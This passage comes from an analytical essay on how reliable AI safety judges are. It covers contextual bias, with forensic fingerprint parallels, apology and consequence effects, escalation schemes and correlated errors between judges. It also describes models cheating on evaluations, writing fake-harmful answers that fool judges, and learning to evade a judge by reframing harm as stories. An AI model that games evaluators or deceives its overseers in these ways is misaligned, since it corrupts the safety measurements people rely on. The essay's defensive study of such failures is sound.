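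Correcting the newer version's score with the older version's error rates raised the average error in the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The correction magnifies any change in the judge's errors, as Fiedler found when two models shared one calibration set.

Some evaluators check a judge by periodically having it regrade a fixed set of labelled outputs. This can reveal a change in the judge but, as Li points out, not a change in errors caused by new outputs, because the set contains none.

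Fixed sets are still useful for checking a judge after it changes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) regraded 4,324 items after an update to Jev, a commercial safety judge. The old and new versions agreed on 98% to 99% of them. On one human-labelled set of 267 harmful responses, the old version confidently passed 30 and the new one 29. The regrading cost 14 cents, so evaluators have little reason to skip it. They can't assume that the next change will be as harmless, since the average error of RAND's best grader more than quadrupled after RAND reworded a rubric. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which presents software for stress-testing judges, likewise found no combination of judge and settings that withstood every change of format and wording.

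### Labelling what the judge passed

To find out whether an error rate carries over, evaluators need human labels for a random sample of each target model's outputs that the judge did not flag. The coin-flip audit describes this as too inefficient, since most of the labels would go to obvious refusals. That is a fair reason to skip unflagged outputs when looking for disagreements, but not when estimating an error rate, because even if only a small share of them are harmful, they can outnumber the harmful outputs the judge caught.

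The check in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* shows how the share of harmful responses a judge misses can depend on how many responses it flags. People labelled 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini had flagged and 100 that it had passed, and found 99 harmful responses in the flagged group and 13 in the passed group. The study concludes that its harm rates are mild underestimates, and within the sample the judge missed only 12% of the harmful responses (13 of 112). But an ordinary evaluation does not contain equal numbers of flagged and passed responses, as this sample does. Suppose the judge flags 10% of a model's responses, and the 100 passed responses are typical of all those it passes. Then 9.9% of all responses are harmful and flagged, while 11.7% are harmful and passed. The true harm rate is 21.6%, more than twice the judge's 10%, and the judge has missed 54% of the harmful responses.

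The number of labels needed depends on how rare harm is. In the example with 10,000 outputs, StrongREJECT's grader caught about 170 harmful ones. If people labelled 299 of the 9,220 unflagged outputs at random and found no harm, they could conclude that fewer than 1% of the unflagged outputs were harmful. But the grader could still have missed up to about 92 harmful outputs, or 35% of all harmful outputs. To show that it missed less than 10%, people would need to label about 1,460 unflagged outputs and find no harm in any of them. Doing this for four target models would take about 5,840 labels. The coin-flip audit collected 6,642, which would be enough and would leave about 800 for flagged outputs. Estimating separate rates for each attack would take several times more labels.

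Evaluators can label fewer outputs overall if they oversample likely mistakes, provided that every output has a known chance of selection and they weight the results accordingly. Lee, Moon and colleagues used a second judge, Qwen3Guard, to find likely mistakes by Jev. People labelled 200 responses from a Llama model near the end of its safety training, including 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. Only 13% of those 60 were harmful. Among responses that both judges had passed, the weighted share of harmful ones was 0.1%. Relying on Qwen3Guard's verdicts alone would have overstated Jev's confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

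Comparing a judge's error rates across target models also requires enough harmful outputs from each. It takes about 200 per model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false negative rate from 10% on one model to 20% on another. None of the 2026 studies of frontier judges described here reports human labels for a random sample of unflagged outputs on that scale for each target model, so how well those judges' error rates carry over is still largely unknown.

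More labels will not help if people cannot agree on them. In the audit of Jev, ten confidently passed responses had human labels of "harmful", and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten. These misses may not be serious failures by the models, because agreement between the two annotators was low (kappa was 0.21) and none of the ten was labeled harmful by both.

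## Do irrelevant context and style change the verdict?

An examiner or an AI judge can also give different verdicts on the same evidence depending on what irrelevant information they see. Forensic scientists call this contextual bias.

### The Madrid fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. An FBI computer searched millions of prints and returned 20 candidates. An examiner decided that one of them, from the Oregon lawyer Brandon Mayfield, matched the print from the bag. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed, as did an independent expert whom a court later appointed. In April, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI still arrested Mayfield on 6 May. Two weeks later, the Spanish police matched the print to an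 Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the court released Mayfield.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated the mistake and reported in 2006. Up to ten features of the print from the bag resembled features in both men's prints, which was extremely unusual. After finding these similarities, the FBI examiners began to reason backwards. They needed Mayfield's clear print to make the comparison, but they also used it to interpret murky details in the print from the bag, and so "found" further similarities that were not there.

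Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The examiners did not know this when they made the identification, but they knew it by the time the Spanish police disagreed. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that this knowledge probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to look again. The second examiner had known the first one's conclusion, but the investigators found no compelling evidence that this had biased him. The court's expert, who was under no pressure to agree with a colleague, had made the same mistake.

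### Experiments on examiners

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used the Madrid case to test whether a misleading story could change a fingerprint examiner's mind. David Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain it could not, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

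The researchers recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at some point in the next 12 months without knowing when. For each examiner, they found a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed all five matches. A colleague then handed each examiner their old pair and described it as the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the story.

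Only one of the five repeated the match. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Examiners sometimes change their answers without any misleading story, and the study had no comparison group to show how often. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) put the usual rate at about 10%. At that rate, the chance that four or more of five examiners would change their answers is about 1 in 2,000. If all five pairs were difficult and the rate was 31%, as it was for difficult identifications in Ulery and colleagues' retest, the chance would still be only 3%. The story therefore almost certainly had an effect, but five examiners are too few to show how large it usually is, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who change their answer runs from 28% to 99%. The story was also unusually strong, since the examiners were practically told that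 the prints did not match.

Weaker hints seem to have weaker effects. In a second study, Dror and Charlton led examiners to believe that a suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments, which is not far above the usual 10%.

The evidence extends beyond fingerprints. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that found 29 studies of confirmation bias in 14 forensic disciplines. Critics of these studies complained of small samples, among other faults. Kukucka replied in *People who live in ivory towers shouldn't throw stones* (2020). He conceded that the 21 studies of working practitioners averaged only 37 participants, but showed that samples had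 grown over time. He also noted that several studies had hidden their tests in routine casework, which makes it hard to recruit many people.

### Two objections to hiding context

Christophe Champod, a fingerprint researcher, argued in a 2014 editorial that research focused mainly on bias would "paralyse forensic science". He accepted that examiners are vulnerable to bias, but he feared that hiding information would cut them off from investigators who need their advice, and that work on bias would distract from developing more objective methods.

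Risinger, Thompson, Jamieson and colleagues (2014), in *Regarding Champod, editorial*, replied that nobody had proposed to study only bias, and that Champod himself had just co-written a government-funded study of fingerprint analysis. They suggested having a case manager talk to investigators and decide what to pass on, while a separate analyst examines the evidence without seeing anything irrelevant. This addresses Champod's worry about advice but requires an extra person. Better methods might eventually make the precautions unnecessary, but Risinger and colleagues thought this was a long way off, even for fingerprints.

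Some examiners object that context can make them more accurate. Kukucka discusses an experiment in which fingerprint examiners first learned the result of a DNA test. They did better when the DNA result pointed to the right answer and worse when it pointed to the wrong one. Since DNA is usually right, examiners who saw the result might make fewer mistakes overall. Kukucka replies that someone with no training could also do well by copying the DNA result, but that wouldn't make them a fingerprint expert. A jury that heard both results would count the DNA evidence twice, believing that two independent tests agreed.

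Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility of forensic pattern-matching evidence*, used a statistical model to examine when irrelevant information helps or harms the legal system. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) summarises the finding that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if context leads examiners to accept a match on weaker similarity.

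### Sequential unmasking

The usual remedy is a procedure called sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which examiners see information. For a fingerprint, it works like this:

1. A case manager removes irrelevant information, such as a confession.
2. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features.
3. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
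4. The examiner documents any change to the original record. In the "linear" version, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, the rules also restrict which changes are allowed.

Step 2 guards against the backward reasoning in the Madrid case, and the Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI require this step. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for other kinds of evidence, in which experts start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. For example, a handwriting expert reads the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

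### Apologies and other surface features

Irrelevant features can change an AI judge's verdict. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models from five families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3, on responses to 576 safety-related prompts. The judges had to say which of two responses was safer, or call a tie. The paper tested whether five "artefacts", features unrelated to safety, affected the verdict.

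In the first test, each judge compared a response with an altered copy of it, so the right answer was always a tie. The researchers measured the net win rate, the share of comparisons the altered copy won minus the share the original won. In the second test, they took pairs of responses from two different models, added the artefact to all of one model's responses, and measured how many percentage points that model's win rate moved.

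| Artefact | What the researchers changed | Largest net win rate against its own original | Largest shift between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | put an apology and a refusal before the unchanged answer | +97% (GPT-4 Turbo) | +15 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Authority | added false sources | −48% (Command R) | −8 (Command R) |
| Halo | added a closing offer of further help | −17% (Claude 3 Sonnet) | +2 (Mixtral 8x7B) |
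| Verbosity | reworded the answer at greater length | −25% (GPT-4 Turbo) | −2 (Mixtral 8x7B) |
| Position | swapped the order of the two responses | 64% towards the first (Llama 3 8B) | 29 towards the second (Claude 3 Haiku) |

The study's best-known claim is that apologetic wording can shift preferences by up to 98% (the detailed results give 97%). The figure means that GPT-4 Turbo nearly always preferred the apologetic copy when two responses were otherwise identical. Even a slight preference can decide every verdict in such a comparison, so the figure does not mean that an apology would get 98% of harmful responses past the judge.

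The 15-point shift is a better guide to the effect on a real comparison. If two models were equally safe but one began every response with an apology, GPT-4 Turbo could give the apologizing model a win rate of about 65%. That is still a serious error, because the model gave a full answer after the apology.

Agreement with human raters did not reveal which judges were vulnerable. Larger models generally agreed with people more often, but they were not consistently more robust. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest this is because a judge can score well by looking for apologies if most safe responses in a test set contain one. To detect this, evaluators need harmful responses that apologise and safe ones that don't. A panel of three judges with partly opposite biases reduced the effects of the artefacts, but apology and position still affected its verdicts.

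In these tests, judges from 2024 or earlier compared responses with each other. Style can also change verdicts on single responses. Eiras and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier missed three times as much harm when responses were rewritten as stories.

### When the request decides the verdict

A user's request can distort a judge's reading of the response. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested this on guard models, which are judges that developers use to filter harmful text. It replaced the responses to 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests with a blank space. A blank space cannot be harmful, yet the request heavily influenced the verdicts, as if the guards were grading the request.

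The same problem affects real responses. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, compared guard models' verdicts on responses with and without the request that prompted them. Including the request systematically changed the verdicts, although safe requests made little difference.

A judge that is swayed by the wording of a request can raise many false alarms, because models often respond safely to malicious requests. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 requests and responses from seven open-weight models, and at least 93% of the responses to malicious requests were safe. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 responses to malicious requests, 70 of them harmful. If the wording of the requests leads it to flag 10% of the 930 safe responses, it will raise 93 false alarms, which is more than the number of harmful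 responses.

One solution is to label responses separately from requests when training a judge, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) does. It gives the example of a request for arson techniques. The request is harmful, but a response that explains how investigators study fires can be safe. An innocent request can also draw a harmful response.

Evaluators can't simply hide the request from the judge, though. "Yes, mix the two and leave them overnight" could be advice about bread dough or a poisonous gas. And if the evaluation defines harm as complying with a harmful request, the judge needs the request to apply that definition.

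### Earlier verdicts

Judges often receive the opinion of an earlier reviewer or a cheaper model along with the work they are grading. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that opinion is wrong. The judges could run code and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving data into a new database. Automatic checks determined the correct verdicts.

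Four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each piece of work three times, and the majority verdict counted. They then repeated the process with an added sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. This overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even a remark from someone who admitted they had "only skimmed" the work overturned about 10%.

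Judges still made harmful reversals when they could check the evidence. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it to agree with the supposed expert. In tests on Sonnet 4.6, opinions attributed to an expert had the largest effect, and those attributed to another AI judge had the smallest, though still substantial, effect.

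A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues therefore argue against hiding earlier opinions altogether. They prefer judges that accept an earlier verdict only when their own investigation supports it.

Suppose an earlier reviewer and a judge are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. With Sonnet 4.6's reversal rates (18% and 30%), showing the judge the reviewer's verdict would raise its accuracy to about 82%. But the judge would also adopt some of the reviewer's mistakes, so when the two agreed, they would be wrong 9% of the time, compared with 6% if the judge had worked alone. The judge would be slightly more accurate but less useful as a check on the reviewer, which is Kukucka's point about DNA and fingerprints.

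Evaluators can keep much of the benefit by passing on a reviewer's evidence without the verdict. A note such as "check whether all 200 rows arrived" directs the judge to a possible problem without giving away the answer. Brown and colleagues studied task success, so the size of the effect on verdicts about harm is uncertain.

### Authors and consequences

Labels describing who wrote a response can also affect the verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini preferred answers labelled as human work to answers labelled as an AI model's, and preferred both to answers of unknown origin. GPT-4o gave even more weight to the label "expert". Swapping the labels "new (2025)" and "old (1950)" on pieces of creative writing shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. These were judgments of quality, but a safety judge that sees the target model's name could be influenced in the same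 way.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told safety judges what consequences their verdicts would have. Three open-weight judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) graded the same 1,520 responses under four conditions. In one, the prompt mentioned no consequences. In the other three, it said low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

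The largest shift on the study's two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, was in DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on borderline harmful responses to HarmBench requests. It flagged 33.1% of them when the prompt mentioned no consequences and 23.3% when it mentioned release to millions of users. The researchers had expected the mention of release to make judges stricter. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the problem.

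The average effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points towards "safe" for each combination of judge and consequence, but their detailed results for the two safety benchmarks give averages of only 0.3 to 2.6 points, or 1.6 overall. They also say that 58 of 72 comparisons went in the lenient direction, but this count includes comparisons with no change. In the detailed results, judges became more lenient in 46 comparisons and stricter in 16, with no change in 10. That still suggests some leniency, though the comparisons overlap because each group of responses appears in nine of them.

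Even a small shift could matter if a model is close to a safety limit. The average shift was about 3.6 points on borderline responses, where a judge's verdict is most likely to affect the result.

### What to hide from a judge

Sequential unmasking suggests a similar procedure for AI judges. The evaluation software can act as the case manager by holding back some information and revealing the rest in a fixed order:

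| Information | What the judge should see |
|---|---|
| Rubric and definition of harm | all of it, from the start |
| Response | the full text, before the request |
| Request and earlier conversation | everything needed to interpret the response, after the judge has described the response |
| Earlier verdicts | nothing, though a reviewer's evidence may be passed on |
| Target model and its developer | nothing, which also makes it harder for a judge to favour models like itself |
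| Name of the attack or test | nothing, unless the rubric depends on it |
| Consequences of the verdict | nothing |
| Order of two responses | both orders, in separate runs |

Before seeing the request, the judge would list what the response contains, such as instructions, factual claims, warnings or a refusal. The software would save this list, then show the judge the request and ask for a verdict. If the verdict relied on something missing from the list, a person could check whether the judge had overlooked it or inferred it from the request. Unlike a human examiner, the judge can also start again with no memory of the first attempt, so evaluators can compare its verdicts with and without each piece of information.

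Blinding is imperfect because a refusal often repeats the request, and a model's writing style may reveal which model it is. Evaluators could have another model rewrite every response in a neutral style, but the rewriting might remove a harmful detail or add one. Hiding relevant context also makes the judge less accurate. A dose of medicine that is safe for an adult may be dangerous for a child, so a judge needs to know that the user mentioned a child. None of the studies described here tested the two-stage procedure on a safety judge, so evaluators should compare its error rates with those of an ordinary prompt before adopting it.

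### Measuring the effect in current judges

Newer judges are not clearly less biased. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) put judges through twelve bias tests and counted how many verdicts changed beyond what chance would explain. Averaged over the tests, GPT-4o changed 8.7 of every 100 verdicts. The median for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, was 9.7. These averages do not measure how many harmful responses a safety judge would miss because of irrelevant context.

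To measure that, evaluators could collect harmful and harmless responses from current target models, labeled by people who saw none of the misleading context. Each judge would grade every response under a neutral prompt, then again with one change, such as an apology, a false earlier verdict or a statement about consequences. Evaluators would also need to repeat the neutral prompt, because judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same input. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between identical runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

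Evaluators should report false positive and false negative rates separately, because a more lenient judge usually misses more harmful responses but wrongly flags fewer harmless ones. They also need large samples to detect small effects. For example, suppose a statement about consequences changes 6% of verdicts on harmful responses from "harmful" to "harmless" and 3% the other way. This raises the false negative rate by 3 percentage points, and evaluators would need about 780 harmful responses for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Gupta and colleagues had at most 150 responses in each group, too few to measure an effect of that size reliably for a single judge and type of response.

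## What happens when errors are exploited or shared?

A judge's average error rate applies to outputs chosen without regard to its verdicts, but many evaluations use those verdicts to select outputs or models. An attacker keeps trying until the judge reports a success, and a developer may keep the model version that the judge flags least. In both cases, the selected outputs contain more of the judge's mistakes than the average rate suggests. Adding a second judge helps much less if both judges make the same mistakes.

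### When one flag counts as a success

False alarms add up when a single flagged response is enough to make an attack a success. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, and an attack makes k independent attempts that all draw harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If f is 0.5%, the chance is 5% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100 and 99.3% after 1,000. After 1,000 attempts, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on nearly every request. To keep the chance below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless output in 20,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 58,000 harmless test outputs with no errors.

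Real attempts are rarely independent, so evaluators need to know how false positives are spread across requests as well as their average rate. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of the responses to one request in 20 and none of the responses to the others. Its average false positive rate is still 0.5%, but 1,000 attempts per request would now produce false successes on only 5% of requests.

Even if the target model sometimes gives harmful answers, the first flagged response is often a false alarm. If 0.1% of responses are harmful and the judge catches 90% of those, 1,000 attempts yield about one correct flag and five false ones, so the first flag is correct about 15% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting more flagged responses, which raises the chance that at least one is harmful. At the overall precision of 22% in that audit, and if the flags were independent, five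 flagged responses would include a harmful one 71% of the time, and it would take 13 to pass 95%. But if the model always handles a request safely, every flag will be false no matter how many are collected, and only a person reading the responses will find that out.

### Models that learn to pass the judge

Training a model to pass a judge can raise the judge's false negative rate. Suppose a model gives 50 harmful answers in every 1,000 and the judge catches 45 of them. If training stops exactly those 45, the model becomes much safer, but the judge misses all five harmful answers that remain, so its false negative rate rises from 10% to 100%. Real training is less precise, but it still rewards a harmful answer the judge misses as much as a safe one.

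Training could also change how harmful answers look without making them rarer. For example, the HarmBench classifier misses more harm in stories, so a model trained against it might score better by learning to write its harmful answers as stories.

When a developer picks the best-scoring of several versions, the winner's score is also partly luck. Grading new responses with the same judge removes the luck, but the judge will still miss the same kinds of errors. Finding those errors takes human labels or a judge with different weaknesses.

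AI models already exploit flaws in other tests, so they can appear to complete difficult tasks when they have not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators must account for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. Eiras and colleagues found that text written to mislead judges made some judges miss all the harmful outputs.

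### Answers that only sound harmful

Models can also cause false alarms on purpose. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) studied models that respond to dangerous requests with answers that sound harmful but contain subtle, deliberate mistakes. These answers fooled every judge tested that read only the model's output. More capable models wrote more convincing ones.

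Paper Notes' summary of the study describes two experiments. In the first, more than 80 models received harmful requests and had to choose between refusing, helping and pretending to help. Their choices varied even within a family. Grok-3 rarely pretended, but Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. In the second, the researchers told models to write harmful-sounding but flawed answers, then gave these to eight judges, including WildGuard and StrongREJECT's grader. The judges reported higher attack success when more capable models wrote the answers. Llama Guard did best, but only because it also missed a lot of real harm. Since the researchers suggested the pretence in both experiments, the results don't show how often models pretend in ordinary evaluations.

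Where models often only pretend to help, this could reverse a comparison between them. Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests, one model refuses 40, pretends to help with 50 and really helps with 10. Another refuses 70 and really helps with 30. A judge that cannot recognise pretence will report attack success of 60% for the first model and 30% for the second, although the second gave three times as much usable help. Checking the judge against human labels will not reveal the mistake if the labels record compliance, as those for *A Coin Flip for Safety* did.

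Judges can label an answer harmful even when a person can easily see that it is useless. In one example from *Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot enthusiastically explains how to send hate mail to a public figure, starting with invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. StrongREJECT's grader, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and WildGuard all labelled the answer harmful, while a person labelled it harmless. The researchers built a set of 5,000 such answers, most of which current judges wrongly flag, and trained models to prefer answers like these if their safeguards fail. This reduced the share of attacks on Qwen3 8B that produced usable help. An evaluator with a weak judge might not detect the improvement.

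Pandey and colleagues consider large judges accurate but too slow. Such judges may be accurate at catching nonsense about stamps, but a wrong temperature in a chemical recipe is harder to catch because the judge has to know the correct temperature.

Evaluators can use maths problems to test judges on subtle mistakes without needing a chemist to check the answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reworded ordinary maths problems to sound harmful, so anyone with the answer key could check the solutions. It also reworded them in unfamiliar but harmless terms, such as magical potions. A model that solves the potion version but fails the harmful-sounding one has the necessary skill and may be holding back. Evaluators could give a judge correct and deliberately wrong solutions to these problems and count how often it mistakes one for the other.

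Panfilov and colleagues had more success with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. According to Paper Notes, probes on three open-weight models flagged over 99% of the fake harmful answers and under 5% of ordinary ones. On the reworded maths problems, they worked well for large models but failed for small ones. Probes require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. They also detect only dishonesty, so they would miss a recipe that is wrong because of an honest mistake.

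### Two judges that miss the same harm

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of harmful outputs, and evaluators count an output as harmful if either judge flags it. If the judges' misses are independent, they will both miss only 1% of the harm. More generally, if each misses a share m and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If two judges each miss 10% of harmful outputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both miss the same output 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%, of the time. The second judge therefore repeats 64% of the first one's misses, whereas a second fingerprint examiner repeated only 15% to 19% of false exclusions. Flagging an output when either judge flags it also adds false alarms. Two judges that each wrongly flag 10% of harmless outputs would together flag 19% if their errors were independent and 13.6% at a correlation of 0.6.

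Shared misses also make it harder to check a model trained against a judge. If a developer uses the first judge to remove 900 of 1,000 harmful outputs, the second judge will catch only 36 of the remaining 100. An evaluator who relied on the second judge's published sensitivity of 90% would divide 36 by 0.9 and estimate that 40 harmful outputs remained instead of 100, even though the developer never trained against that judge.

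A correlation of 0.6 between judges' errors is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between pairs of responses with known preferred answers. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the average correlation between their errors was 0.60. The three judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Three independent judges of that accuracy would have reached about 80%. On 400 pairs from a general benchmark, RewardBench, the judges' accuracies were much higher, at 91% to 93%. Their errors still had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

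In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same verdict on 319 items, and that verdict was wrong on 29 of them. Some of these items were ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But when Kohli allowed for how much people disagreed on each item, most of the shortfall from nine effective votes remained.

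Researchers often convert correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight set-ups, RewardBench | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, safety preferences | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Seven model families, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
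| Set-ups labelling online shopping data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6 when the correlation ρ is 0.39, however many judges evaluators add. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It matters most for claims of statistical significance. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but an analysis that treated the votes as independent found significant differences in up to 28% of samples where a proper analysis found none.

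A panel can still outperform every judge on it, as the 21-judge panel in *SynthAVE* (2026) did (last row of the table). But in one of Kohli's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right on 84% of items, while the panel was right on only 78%. More sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panels and independent judges.

The choice of judges makes more difference, though using judges from different companies may not be enough. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation for frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as for three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between frontier and small open-weight judges was only 0.07. Combining these two groups gave the best majority vote on the safety pairs, 71%, but did slightly worse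 on RewardBench than the three frontier judges alone, because the small models were much less accurate.

Specialised safety judges share errors too. When three of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* misjudged a response, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time, compared with a little over 50% overall.

### Judges that favour similar models

A judge can also share errors with the target model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

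Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and a target model on 60%, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the judge will wrongly accept 9% of the target's answers and score it at 64%. If both had picked their wrong answers at random, the score would have been 60%. In the study, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated stronger models, because such a judge marks a right answer as wrong whenever it gets the question wrong itself.

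Most judges decide whether an answer is correct without a fixed key. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such judges on answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. Each model also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which let the researchers measure its accuracy and how far its mistakes overlapped with the judge's beyond chance. The correlation between a judge's scores and this overlap averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because better models also resembled the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

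For example, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B above Llama 3.1 70B, marking 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

Earlier research found that judges prefer their own outputs, so evaluators often use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't enough if the judge and the model it evaluates make similar mistakes. The study is observational, and all its judges date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges may share more errors, since the researchers found that mistakes across 130 models became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers.

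These studies used questions with known answers, but the same bias could also affect verdicts on harm. A model that fails to recognise a request as dangerous may answer it, and a judge with the same gap in its knowledge may rate the answer as safe. Giving the judge outside evidence should help. OpenAI did this when it let o3 check GPT-5's claims on the web.

### Passing uncertain cases upwards

Evaluators can limit a judge's mistakes by letting it decide only the cases on which it is confident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a system that starts with a cheap judge and passes uncertain cases to stronger ones:

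1. People state their preferences on a calibration set, typically 500 pairs of responses.
2. The judge grades each pair several times, with different examples of human preferences in its prompt. Its confidence is high if the gradings agree.
3. The software starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. It stops before the upper bound on the judge's disagreement with people, among cases above the threshold, exceeds a chosen limit.
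4. In use, each judge decides the cases above its threshold and passes on the rest. If no judge is confident, the system gives no verdict, and a person can decide.

The system guarantees that its verdicts will agree with human preferences at least as often as the evaluator specified, with a probability of 90% in the experiments. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 78% of the time. With a target of 85%, the system decided 63% of cases, met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials, and used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of the decisions. The guarantee assumes that the calibration set comes from the same source as the cases the system will judge. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on one group of chatbots and tested on another, the system still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but it decided slightly fewer cases.

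This guarantee is too weak for rare harm, because a judge that confidently passes everything would meet a 95% target whenever fewer than 5% of outputs are harmful. A version for safety evaluations would need to limit the share of harmful outputs among those the judge confidently passes. To show that this share is below 0.1%, people would need to label about 3,000 of those outputs and find no harm in any of them.

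Escalation also cannot correct a mistake the first judge makes confidently, because the case is never passed on. An answer written to fool that judge may cause this kind of mistake. When a case is passed on, a stronger judge may make the same mistake, and these cases are also harder for people. In Jung and colleagues' study, an average of 90% of people backed the majority preference on cases the system decided, compared with 82% on those it left undecided.

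### What the error rate has to describe

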